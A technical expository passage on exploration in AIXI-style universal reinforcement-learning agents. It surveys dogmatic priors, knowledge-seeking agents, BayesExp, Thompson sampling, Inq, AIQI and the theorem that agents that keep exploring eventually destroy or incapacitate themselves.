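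This rule works poorly against the dogmatic prior. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bad machine can run any program for the reference machine with only 7 extra bits. For the reference machine to run the bad machine's programs, the extra length depends mainly on the policy, and "always press green" has a very short program. A stricter rule would only weaken the dogma. If we allowed 4 extra bits, somebody could still choose $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the agent would follow the policy whenever it expected more than 0.1 from doing so. With just 1 extra bit, $\varepsilon$ could be 0.5.

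The rule also depends on the choice of reference machine. If the dogmatic machine were the reference, it would pass the test perfectly, and ordinary machines would need a translator instead. Leike and Hutter observe that the rule only moves the problem from one machine to another.

### Müller's search for a natural machine

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to solve the problem without a reference machine. He starts with an ordinary machine, $U_{\text{nice}}$, and a string $s$ of a million coin tosses. He then defines a second machine, $U_{\text{bad}}$, which prints $s$ if its input is 0. If the input starts with 1, it passes the rest to $U_{\text{nice}}$. Both machines are universal, but $s$ has a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ on the first and more than 1/2 on the second.

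$U_{\text{bad}}$ can imitate $U_{\text{nice}}$ with one extra bit, but $U_{\text{nice}}$ needs all million bits of $s$ to imitate $U_{\text{bad}}$. Müller proposed that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. He imagined a random walk among all universal machines. At each step, the current machine receives a random bit and then behaves like some other machine, which becomes the next stop on the walk. If the walk settled into a steady pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine is, regardless of where the walk began.

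Müller proved that no such steady pattern exists. He constructed an endless series of machines, each of which imitates the next with a probability that rises quickly towards 1. A walk that enters the series has a positive chance of never leaving it, so it doesn't keep returning to the other machines. He compared these machines to computer viruses because each one mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

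The walk does settle down in some smaller sets of machines, but then we have to choose a set. Müller shows that there can't be a single natural choice. If we take a suitable set and rename the outputs of all its machines in the same way, we get another set that works just as well. A physicist who describes a box of gas, for example, may list the positions of the particles first or their velocities first, and these two descriptions can differ in complexity. Müller proves that his own method can't remove the dependence on the machine, and he argues that every other attempt must fail because it will face the same ambiguity.

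Even a successful version of the walk might not have helped AIXI much. It would have separated $U_{\text{nice}}$ from $U_{\text{bad}}$ because imitation takes a single bit in one direction and a million in the other. But with a machine that is dogmatic about "always press green", imitation takes few bits in either direction.

Averaging over all universal machines doesn't avoid the choice of machine either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies predictors that put a prior on the machines themselves, and finds that including all universal machines leads to the same class of priors as picking one machine. Its partial conclusion about natural machines is that a class of machines with good properties must not allow arbitrary weights. That would rule out the free choice of weights behind the dogmatic prior, but it doesn't determine which weights to allow.

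*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) suggests that the machine should ideally make the Legg–Hutter score symmetric. One symmetric choice would give every environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which a reward of $r$ becomes $1-r$. An agent that acts at random would then score exactly 1/2. This weighting would block the simplest dogmatic prior, because an environment that punishes the agent for pressing red would have an equally weighted mirror image that rewards it just as much.

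But symmetry doesn't block every dogmatic prior. Suppose the punishing environment always starts with a reward of 1. Its twin then starts with a reward of 0. If the agent's first reward is 1, it rules out the twin but not the punishing environment.

### Better priors or forced exploration

The LessWrong commenter who blamed the prior for AIXI's failures instead concluded from the dogmatic prior that a prior can be universal without being good, so the task is to find a good one.

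Another participant proposed a learning phase in which a human operator overrides the agent's choices and makes it try many actions. This would work against the dogmatic prior about "always press green", since one forced press of red would show that nothing terrible happens. The commenter replied with a prior that strongly favours a world exactly like ours, except that wonderful things happen if somebody blows up the sun. No safe learning phase could provide evidence against that belief. An operator who doesn't know which false beliefs the prior contains also can't tell when the agent has explored enough.

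The commenter also argued that no minimum amount of exploration would suit every prior. Suppose two theories of physics fit everything observed so far, and the only experiment that could distinguish them would destroy the universe if the first theory is true. Whether to run the experiment should depend on how likely the first theory is, and a rule that made the agent explore regardless would ignore that probability.

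This is a strong argument against exploring blindly, but the commenter had no definition of a good prior. One participant answered that there is no correct prior, since a prior is only as good as the probability it gives to the actual world. We could compare priors by how well they fit the data, but we would then need a prior over priors. Müller's result about renaming supports this scepticism. The commenter suggested that there might be a prior that is right for a particular person, which one could somehow extract and build into a machine.

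A better prior also can't achieve everything AIXI's critics ask for. It could remove the absurd cases, such as the agent that stays with the worst slot machine for life, but by Orseau's theorem AIXI would still miss some late changes in its environment under any universal prior. Defenders of this approach therefore have to give up asymptotic optimality as a goal. Leike and Hutter point out that adding an exploration component to AIXI can instead make the agent weakly asymptotically optimal, whatever machine defines its prior.

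The two approaches could be combined if somebody found a "semi-good" prior that a known amount of forced exploration would reliably turn into a good one. As far as the commenter knew, nobody had proposed such a prior.

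## Agents that add exploration to AIXI

AIXI's beliefs about actions it avoids can stay wrong forever, because only trying those actions would correct them. Several later agents keep its universal class of hypotheses and its Bayesian updating but try unfamiliar actions more often. Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 agent explores at random times, and its guarantee covers only deterministic environments. Its successors can also handle stochastic environments, and most have better reasons for choosing when to explore.

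### Agents that seek knowledge instead of reward

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) removed reward from the problem. His agent tries to learn as much as it can about its environment, so it never has to trade exploration against exploitation. It plans ahead as AIXI does, but sums knowledge instead of rewards. Orseau pointed out that such an agent needs no teacher. *AIXIjs* also motivates this design by noting that a designer's choice of rewards is arbitrary, while the knowledge in a percept depends only on the class of environments and the prior.

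The earliest version, the *entropy-seeking* agent, measures knowledge by surprise. It gives a percept $e$ the score $-\log_2 \xi(e\mid h,a)$, which is 1 bit if the mixture gave $e$ a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits if it gave $e$ 1/1,024. The expected score of an action is the *entropy* of the next percept, a standard measure of how unpredictable it is.

Surprise is a good measure of learning if no environment in the class involves chance. The agent can then be unsure about a percept only because the environments in the class disagree about it, so every surprise rules some of them out. Random noise, such as television static, keeps surprising the agent without teaching it how its environment works. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau said that his first agent might get addicted to noise and stare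 at a detuned television forever.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, solved this by scoring changes in the agent's beliefs. The *information gain* of a percept $e$ after history $h$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}(e\mid h) \;=\; \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu\mid he)\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid he)}{w(\nu\mid h)} .$$

If the percept doesn't change any of the weights, every logarithm is zero, so the gain is zero. Leike instead defines the gain as the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The two definitions can differ for a single percept, but they have the same expected value under $\xi$.

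Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.9 to an environment where a red button always lights a lamp, and 0.1 to one where it never does. In both environments, a blue button turns a screen black or white at random.

| Button | Entropy of the next percept | Average entropy if the agent knew the environment | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Red | 0.469 bits | 0 | 0.469 bits |

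The entropy-seeking agent presses blue. This doesn't change its beliefs, so it keeps pressing blue and never finds out about the lamp. The information-seeking agent presses red and learns from a single press which environment it is in.

The expected information gain is the difference between the two middle columns:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}[\mathrm{IG}] \;=\; H(\xi) \;-\; \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu\mid h)\,H(\nu) .$$

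Here $H(\xi)$ is the entropy of the next percept under the mixture, and $H(\nu)$ is its entropy if $\nu$ is the true environment. Subtracting the second term removes the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew the true environment. For pure noise, the difference is zero. In deterministic environments, the second term is zero, so the two agents have the same objective.

Orseau and colleagues prove that the information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI's on-policy convergence doesn't ensure. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent has a finite amount to learn, so the information gain it expects must shrink toward zero. Because the agent always follows the policy with the highest expected gain, the expected gain of every other policy must shrink toward zero too. This can happen only if the mixture comes to predict the results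 of every policy almost correctly. Orseau and colleagues also show that the agent avoids inescapable traps.

According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both kinds of knowledge-seeking agent are strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. They are optimal at collecting knowledge, so the result is consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's proof that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal for reward in all of these environments.

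In the earlier slot machine example, where arm A always pays 0.5 and arm B pays either 1 or nothing, an information-seeking agent pulls B once to find out which. Afterwards, it has no reason to prefer the better arm.

### BayesExp

In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Lattimore combined the information-seeking agent with AIXI. The resulting agent, BayesExp, repeats this procedure:

1. Calculate the most information that any policy can be expected to gain over the next effective horizon.
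2. If this exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, follow the most informative policy for the whole effective horizon.
3. Otherwise, take AIXI's action for one cycle.

The threshold falls toward zero as the agent ages. With a 5% chance that arm B pays, pulling B has an expected information gain of 0.286 bits. AIXI with a discount factor of 0.9 never pulls B, but BayesExp pulls it as soon as the threshold is below 0.286 bits. If the chance were one in a thousand, the expected gain would be 0.011 bits, and BayesExp would have to wait longer before pulling B.

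The agent's initial uncertainty limits how often it explores. If its prior has an entropy of 20 bits, it can expect to gain at most 20 bits of information in its lifetime. With a threshold fixed at 0.01 bits, it would expect at most 2,000 periods of exploration of 44 cycles each, or 88,000 cycles in total. But a fixed threshold would leave the agent ignorant of anything less informative than that. The threshold therefore has to keep falling, but slowly enough that exploration takes up an ever smaller share of the agent's time.

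When BayesExp isn't exploring, it would learn little from following any policy over the next effective horizon. The mixture's predictions are then nearly right for every policy, including those the agent doesn't plan to follow, so AIXI's action is nearly optimal in the true environment.

Orseau's counterexample was an environment that changes after AIXI tries an action for the last time. BayesExp never stops trying the action in that environment. As long as it gives some weight to a late change, testing for one has some expected information gain, and the threshold for exploring eventually falls below that gain.

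A dogmatic prior doesn't stop BayesExp from exploring either. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that pressing red ends all future reward, and one press would show whether this is true. That press has an expected information gain of about 0.08 bits. Once the agent has little left to learn from pressing green and the threshold is low enough, BayesExp presses red, even if the punishment is real.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues report in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in classes of stochastic environments, provided that the effective horizon becomes small compared with the agent's age. Discount weights of $1/t^2$ do not meet this condition. BayesExp makes no random choices, so by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem it cannot be strongly asymptotically optimal.

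### Thompson sampling

In 1933, William Thompson proposed a rule for problems like the slot machine, which is to draw a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and then act as if it were true. Leike and colleagues extend this to general environments. Their agent draws an environment $\rho$ from its posterior (the weights after updating on the history), follows the best policy for $\rho$ for one effective horizon, and then draws again. An earlier proposal by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun drew a new environment in every cycle, but its guarantee required a finite class and strong assumptions about how similar the environments were.

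The agent in this example gives arm B a 5% chance of paying, with a discount factor of 0.9 and periods of 44 cycles. In each period, it has a 5% chance of drawing the environment where B pays. In the other periods it pulls A and learns nothing, so the chance stays at 5%. On average, it first tries B in the twentieth period, after about 840 cycles. If B doesn't pay, the first pull proves it, but the agent may keep pulling B until the period ends.

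Leike and colleagues prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, so its expected gap goes to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_T}_{\mu}\!\left[\,V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi_T}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\,\right] \;\to\; 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty .$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the Thompson-sampling policy. The class can be any countable class that contains the true environment $\mu$, with any prior that gives each member positive weight. The proof doesn't need the horizon condition that BayesExp requires.

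The agent escapes AIXI's failure because it never rules out following a policy that is best in some plausible environment. If an environment $\rho$ keeps a substantial weight, the agent keeps having a substantial chance of drawing it and following its best policy, $\pi^*_\rho$. The same is true of the best policy for the true environment, $\pi^*_\mu$. If $\mu$ and $\rho$ disagreed about the results of either policy, the agent would sooner or later follow it and discover which was wrong. So for any environment the agent is likely to draw late in its life,

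$$V^{*}_{\mu} \;=\; V^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\mu} \;\approx\; V^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\rho} \;\le\; V^{\pi^*_\rho}_{\rho} \;\approx\; V^{\pi^*_\rho}_{\mu} .$$

The middle inequality holds because no policy does better in $\rho$ than $\pi^*_\rho$. The whole chain shows that $\pi^*_\rho$ also does nearly as well in the true environment as the best policy there, even if $\rho$ is false.

Asymptotic optimality in mean allows an agent to keep making bad mistakes forever if their probability goes to zero, whereas weak asymptotic optimality allows them if the share of the agent's time they take up goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues (2019) describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike and colleagues leave that question open.

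"Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments" shows that a Thompson sampling agent isn't strongly asymptotically optimal. In the paper's example, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2, and a door two steps away might unlock at any time and lead to a higher reward. In the true environment, the door never unlocks. However often the agent finds it locked, it might still unlock later, so the agent tests it infinitely often. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning back after the first step has a value of 0.45, while going on has a value of at most 0.405. The agent always goes on, because it follows the policy it has drawn to the end of the period. The gap between the optimal value and the agent's value therefore returns to at least 0.045 infinitely often.

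Thompson sampling can score very well or very badly by AIXI's own standard. If the mixture $\xi$ is a member of the class and has a prior weight of 0.99, the agent draws $\xi$ in 99% of its periods and acts exactly like AIXI in those periods. Bayesian updating doesn't change that weight. The agent can therefore have a Legg–Hutter score close to AIXI's and still be asymptotically optimal in mean.

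Thompson sampling does badly when a safe arm gives a reward of 0.95 and exactly one of 100 other arms gives 1, while the rest give nothing. A Bayes-optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.9 always pulls the safe arm, so over 100 pulls it gets 5 units less reward than an agent that knows the right arm. Thompson sampling never pulls the safe arm, because it isn't the best arm in any of the 100 possible environments. It tries about 50 arms on average before finding the right one, and Leike and colleagues put its loss over the same 100 pulls at about 50.

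They also bound the agent's *regret*, the undiscounted reward it loses compared with the best informed policy. An agent that falls into a trap may lose reward in every later cycle, so they assume that the environment is *recoverable*. In a recoverable environment, an agent that switches to the best policy after following the worst one for a long time can expect almost the same value as if it had followed the best one from the start. If the discount weights are also positive and decreasing, and the horizon becomes small compared with the agent's age, the regret per cycle goes to zero.

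Recoverability is a strong condition when the discount factor is constant, because the agent's horizon doesn't grow and recovery would have to get faster and faster. With discount weights of $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the horizon grows, and many environments with finitely many states are recoverable, even if the agent can't see the state directly.

BayesExp and Thompson sampling also differ in what they investigate. If there were a library of facts that could never help the agent earn reward, BayesExp would study it whenever the expected information gain exceeded the threshold. A Thompson sampling agent would have no reason to enter, since reading there isn't part of the best policy in any environment. Leike and colleagues call the Thompson sampling agent's exploration more reward-oriented, and note that the agent may never learn to predict the results of every action.

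### Optimistic and inquisitive agents

Peter Sunehag and Hutter proposed *optimistic* agents in 2012. Such an agent considers the environments that still fit its history, picks the one where it could attain the highest value, and follows the best policy for that environment. On the two-armed slot machine, it would pull B immediately, however unlikely B was to pay.

If the rewards arrive as the chosen environment predicted, the agent does at least as well as the best policy for the true environment would, because the true environment was also on the list. If they don't, the agent crosses the chosen environment off. In a finite class of deterministic environments, this can happen only finitely many times, after which the agent acts optimally. The choice doesn't depend on the prior weights, so a dogmatic prior can't stop the agent from exploring. Infinite classes are harder, because after every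 failure there may be another environment that predicts success next time. Sunehag and Hutter's later work extends the approach by adding environments gradually.

Cohen and colleagues combine information gain with random choice to get strong asymptotic optimality. Their agent, Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), usually takes the Bayes-optimal action. It also considers *expeditions* of every length $m$, which are plans for gaining as much information as possible in $m$ cycles. In each cycle, it takes the next step of a given expedition with probability

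$$\rho \;=\; \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}\right\},$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the expedition's expected information gain and $\eta$ is a positive constant. An expedition of length $m$ could have started in any of $m$ cycles, so the first term limits the total probability for that length to $\frac{1}{m(m+1)}$. This is 1/2 for one-step expeditions, 1/6 for two-step ones and 1/12 for three-step ones, and over all lengths it adds up to 1.

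Inq never commits itself to finishing an expedition. To complete a ten-step expedition, it must randomly choose to continue ten cycles in a row. An agent that committed itself to long expeditions would repeatedly lower its own value, as Thompson sampling does with the locked door, even though committing looks more efficient.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the gap between Inq's value and the best possible value goes to zero with probability one in every computable environment, including stochastic ones. The proof assumes that the prior has finite entropy and the horizon is bounded. Inq's probability of exploring depends on how much it expects to learn. Because it has a finite amount to learn, this probability goes to zero, which can happen only if Inq expects to learn little from any further expedition. At that point, the Bayes-optimal action is nearly the best one.

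Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof relied on a cycle after which a deterministic agent never again repeats some unrewarding action enough times in a row. Inq has no such cycle, because its chance of repeating the action that many times can shrink without ever reaching zero. Cohen and colleagues suspect that their result fails if the horizon keeps growing, because the agent would have to predict ever further ahead. They "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class.

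### AIQI: learning returns without a model

AIXI and all these variants use a model of the environment to calculate what would happen under different plans. Many practical learning programs are instead *model-free*, meaning they learn directly how much reward tends to follow each action. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, or Universal AI with Q-Induction, the first model-free agent with a proof of near-optimality in general environments.

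AIQI estimates the *Q-value* of each action, the value of taking that action now and then continuing with its own policy. It learns these values from its past *returns*. The return in cycle $t$ is the discounted reward over the next $H$ cycles,

$$(1-\gamma)\,\bigl(r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}\, r_{t+H-1}\bigr) .$$

The agent rounds each return down to a multiple of $1/M$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 3$, rewards of 1, 0 and 1 give a return of 0.181, which rounds down to 0.1 when $M = 10$.

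The agent applies Solomonoff's method to these numbers. It has a class of *return-predictors*, each of which gives a probability for every possible return, given the history and the next action. It mixes their predictions using weights that it updates by Bayes' rule. With probability $1-\tau$ it takes the action with the highest expected return, and with probability $\tau$ it chooses an action uniformly at random.

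Each return becomes known only after $H$ cycles, so Kim and Lee use $N$ separate mixtures, where $N$ is at least $H$, and each mixture handles every $N$th cycle. With $H = 3$ and $N = 4$, the mixture for cycle 10 learns from the returns of cycles 6 and 2. The three rewards that determine the return of cycle 6 have arrived by then, but the return of cycle 9 would depend on rewards that have not.

Suppose AIQI has so far mostly pulled arm A, which pays 0.5, and that B would pay 1. With $\tau = 0.01$, it pulls B by chance about once in 200 cycles. Such a pull gives a reward of 1 immediately and then about 0.5 per cycle after the agent goes back to A. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a long horizon, the return is about 0.55, which is more than the 0.5 from staying with A, so AIQI starts to choose B once its estimates are accurate enough. The return from B then rises toward 1 because AIQI also chooses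 B in later cycles. AIQI settles on B by repeatedly choosing the action that looks best given its current behavior, without ever planning a permanent switch.

### Why AIQI comes close to the best policy

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is *strongly asymptotically ε-optimal*. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, suitable settings ensure that, with probability one,

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\;\bigl(V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\bigr)\;\le\;\varepsilon .$$

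The gap may exceed any level above $\varepsilon$ for a while, but not forever. For $\varepsilon$ below 1/4, no deterministic policy can achieve this in all computable environments, so AIXI can't either. AIQI's gap doesn't reach zero because AIQI never stops acting at random. The theorem requires geometric or faster discounting and a condition on the predictors.

Accurate Q-values only tell the agent how good an action is if it behaves as usual afterwards, yet the best policy might differ from the agent's at every step. Kim and Lee get from one to the other with the bound

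$$V^{*}_{\nu}-V^{\pi}_{\nu} \;\le\; \gamma^{L} \;+\; \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\gamma^{l}\,d_l .$$

Here $d_l$ is the average amount the agent could gain by changing only its action $l$ cycles from now, in the futures that a certain deterministic policy would lead to. If no single change in the next $L$ cycles would help much, then no whole plan would help much either, except through rewards more than $L$ cycles away.

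The Q-values have to be accurate in these imagined futures too, even those the agent would normally avoid. AIQI's random actions make this possible. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions available, the agent takes any given sequence of $L$ actions with probability at least $(\tau/|\mathcal{A}|)^L$, and this minimum never falls because $\tau$ is fixed. Every plan of that length is therefore on-policy, and the agent's predictions become correct for all of them.

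The theorem guarantees little about speed. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, its settings are $\tau = 0.001$, $M = 1{,}000$, $H = 66$ and $N = 104$, which makes $L = 39$. With two actions, the guaranteed minimum probability of a particular run of 39 actions is about $10^{-129}$. The actual probability may often be much higher, since the agent's preferred actions will match part of the run, but the theorem doesn't establish how much higher.

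Kim and Lee use the same result to show that AIQI is asymptotically $\varepsilon$-Bayes-optimal. As AIQI collects more data, its value in AIXI's mixture comes within $\varepsilon$ of the highest value any policy could attain from the same history.

### The grain-of-truth condition

A Bayesian agent can learn the truth only if its prior gives the truth some weight, a requirement game theorists call a *grain of truth*. For AIXI, this means that the true environment must belong to its class of environments, which is the same whatever AIXI does. AIQI's predictors must also describe the returns AIQI will get, which depend on its future actions. Those actions depend on the predictors, so the class of predictors must contain a correct description of an agent that uses that same class.

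The class of all computable predictors may be too small, because a mixture of all of them is incomputable and an agent that uses it may behave in ways that no computable predictor describes. Kim and Lee adopt an existing solution, the *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. It answers at random when any definite answer would lead to a contradiction.

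Kim and Lee include in the class every return-predictor that a program could estimate with the help of such an oracle, and they assume that the environment can be estimated in the same way. AIQI's own policy can then be estimated this way too, provided AIQI is allowed to break ties at random, so the class contains the predictor it needs. The condition can therefore be met, but only by an agent with access to an oracle that no ordinary program can provide.

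The same approach applies to several interacting AIQI agents, each treating the others as part of its environment. If every agent meets the conditions, they converge to an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own policy.

### Learning from another agent's actions

When another policy has produced the history, and some policy can learn to act optimally from it, AIXI can too. This advantage is a version of the self-optimising property, and Kim and Lee prove that AIQI lacks it, even if we allow a small error.

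In a simple case of their counterexample, each episode has two presses, each either green or red. Two greens earn a reward of 1, green followed by red earns nothing, and any episode that begins with red earns 0.2. The agent watches another policy that sometimes begins with green but then presses green again only 10% of the time. The average reward after a first press of green is therefore 0.1, half the reward for starting with red.

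An agent that learned the rules would know that pressing green twice earns 1. AIQI learns only how much reward followed each first press, so it prefers to start with red. Its estimate is correct for the policy it observed but misleading about what it could do itself. In the theorem, the other policy chooses the actions forever, so AIQI can never correct its estimates by trying actions itself.

### A new proof for Self-AIXI

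AIQI developed from Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI learns models of its environment and its own behaviour. It uses them to estimate the value of taking each action and then behaving as usual, and chooses the action with the highest estimate. Neither agent searches through future plans, but only Self-AIXI needs a model of the environment.

Catt and colleagues offered a proof that Self-AIXI is asymptotically optimal. Kim and Lee, citing a criticism by Cole Wyeth, say that the proof depends on unjustified assumptions. One of these, "off-policy sensibility", concerns the agent's beliefs about actions it does not usually take, which are also the beliefs that go wrong in AIXI.

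Kim and Lee avoid this assumption by making Self-AIXI act at random with probability $\tau$. Its two models then become accurate for all plans of any fixed length, and the rest of the proof for AIQI applies almost unchanged. The agent's policy class must still contain its own policy, and the remaining gap $\varepsilon$ depends on $\tau$. The result therefore applies to a modified agent and doesn't show that the original Self-AIXI explores enough.

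### The experiments with AIQI

Kim and Lee also tested a computable version of AIQI. They replaced the universal mixture with *context tree weighting*, a fast method that predicts the next bit by combining forecasts based on different lengths of recent data. They compared this program, AIQI-CTW, with MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that uses context tree weighting to model the environment and random simulations to plan.

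The programs played rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker (a two-player game with three cards), and a game of finding a goal on a 4×4 grid. The rock-paper-scissors opponent repeated rock after winning with it and otherwise played at random. Kim and Lee ran each experiment eight times and plotted the average recent reward against computing time.

AIQI-CTW did better in all three games given the computing time available. It spends far less time on each decision because it doesn't simulate future plans. AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000 cycles and MC-AIXI-CTW for 10,000, and Kim and Lee reduced the number of simulations that MC-AIXI-CTW used on the grid. They note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation. The experiments therefore support the claim that AIQI-CTW needs less computation to perform well, but they don't show that it learns more from each cycle.

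They also don't test the optimality theorem. The theorem requires $N$ to be larger than $H$ and assumes a fixed rate of random actions, but the program used $N = H$ and began with almost entirely random actions, gradually reducing them to a minimum rate of 1%. Kim and Lee don't show that context tree weighting satisfies the grain-of-truth condition either.

### How the guarantees compare

| Agent | How it explores | Guarantee | Main conditions |
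|---|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking agent | Always follows the most informative policy | Learns to predict the results of all actions, but ignores reward | Countable class containing the true environment |
| BayesExp | For one effective horizon, when expected information gain exceeds a falling threshold | Weak asymptotic optimality | Horizon becomes small compared with the agent's age |
| Thompson sampling | Follows the best policy for an environment drawn from the posterior | Asymptotic optimality in mean | Countable class containing the true environment |
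| Optimistic agent | Follows the best policy for the most favourable environment that fits the history | Acts optimally after finitely many failures | Finite class without chance, in the simplest version |
| Inq | At random, more often when it expects to learn more | Strong asymptotic optimality | Bounded horizon, prior with finite entropy |
| AIQI | At random, at a fixed rate | Strong asymptotic ε-optimality | Grain of truth, geometric or faster discounting |
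| Self-AIXI with random actions | At random, at a fixed rate | Asymptotic ε-optimality, with ε depending on the rate | Grain of truth for both models |

Inq reaches strong optimality only with a bounded horizon. Thompson sampling has a weaker guarantee, but it can be more useful because it also holds when the horizon grows as fast as the agent's age. For classes as large as AIXI's, none of these theorems gives the time an agent will take to become good. Leike and colleagues think definite rates of convergence are probably impossible for such classes.

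No computable agent can have Inq's guarantee in the class of all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter proved this for deterministic policies, and Cohen and colleagues say that a simple change to the proof extends the result to policies that involve chance. Inq is computable for some smaller classes, such as finite ones. An approximation of Inq performed about as well as BayesExp in small gridworlds.

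As Cohen and colleagues point out, an agent that has explored its way into a trap still counts as asymptotically optimal.

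## Why more exploration can be worse

Many objections to AIXI's exploration rely on the assumption that a good agent must be asymptotically optimal. But that standard doesn't measure how bad the agent's position has become. Suppose one agent earns 0.85 per cycle where the best policy would earn 0.9, and another has fallen into a pit where no policy can earn more than 0.01. If both continue like this forever, the first agent fails the test because it stays 0.05 below the best policy, while the second passes because it earns 0.01, the most any policy can earn in the pit.

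In their paper on bad priors, Leike and Hutter doubted that weak asymptotic optimality was a good standard, although it was the only nontrivial one they knew of that an agent could meet in all computable environments. An agent can meet it by walking into traps, where the best policy may be very simple. They also thought it demands too much exploration. To meet it, BayesExp must take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, such as pressing a red button that it is 99% sure will end all future reward. Leike and Hutter left open what a better standard would be.

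### The theorem about curiosity

Cohen and colleagues proved a more general result in the 2020 paper that also contains the earlier example of an agent that stops exploring. Their theorem covers agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and it makes one assumption about the true environment $\mu$. This "No Heaven" assumption is that no policy $\pi$ has a value that comes arbitrarily close to 1 again and again:

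$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) < 1 \quad\text{with probability one.}$$

The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as such rewards don't fill nearly all of its effective horizon.

The theorem states that if $\mu$ satisfies this assumption and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for every event $E$, with probability one, either $E$ happens or $E$ becomes *inaccessible*. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it. More exactly, there must be

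- a situation that recurs infinitely often and that a program can recognise from the history;
- a computable plan that, if the agent follows it for some fixed number of cycles from that situation, causes $E$ with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$.

Now let $E$ be the destruction of the agent. The theorem implies that the agent will either be destroyed or reach a point after which it no longer gets such opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act to reach that point. Staff at mental hospitals know that even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction.

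The proof doesn't require a particular definition of destruction. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the theorem is slightly weaker because it also requires that the recurring situation take up a share of the agent's time that doesn't shrink to zero.

### Why such an agent tries everything

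Suppose the agent passes a lever infinitely often but pulls it only five times. Consider a second environment that behaves exactly like $\mu$ until the sixth pull, then gives a reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable, because its program only has to follow the rules of $\mu$ and count the pulls.

The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it never makes the sixth pull in either. In the second one, pulling the lever would have a value of 1 every time the agent passes it. By the No Heaven assumption, the value of the agent's own policy stays below 1 by at least some fixed amount, so the gap never closes and the agent isn't strongly asymptotically optimal. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must therefore pull the lever infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues extend this argument from single actions to computable plans of any fixed length.

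If each pull has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has at most about a 37% chance of surviving 100 pulls and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Over infinitely many pulls, its chance of survival is zero.

AIXI fails in Orseau's counterexample because it stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem about what happens to agents that avoid this failure by exploring forever.

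Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all explore enough to destroy or incapacitate themselves, even in environments that violate the No Heaven assumption. AIQI will too, because it never stops taking random actions. With two actions and a random rate of 0.001, it has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of pulling a lever each time it faces one.

The theorem does not specify when the disaster will happen. An agent that explores less and less often might survive for a very long time, and someone who needs it for only ten years could accept that risk. But asymptotic optimality is also a guarantee about the infinite future, so anyone who values it for that reason has to accept the theorem's conclusion.

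Researchers already knew that agents designed to keep their total losses low in ergodic environments fall into traps when an environment has them. Asymptotic optimality ignores past losses and so demands much less, which is why Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing a great deal.

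### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that decides when to explore but always lets a mentor choose the exploratory actions. The mentor might be a human or an older program that people trust, and it doesn't have to be good at earning reward.

Mentee has one prior over environments and another over the policies that the mentor might be following. It updates its beliefs about the mentor only when the mentor acts. When Mentee chooses for itself, it takes the Bayes-optimal action. It hands over control with probability

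$$\beta \;=\; \sum_{m\ge 1}\frac{G_m}{m(m+1)} .$$

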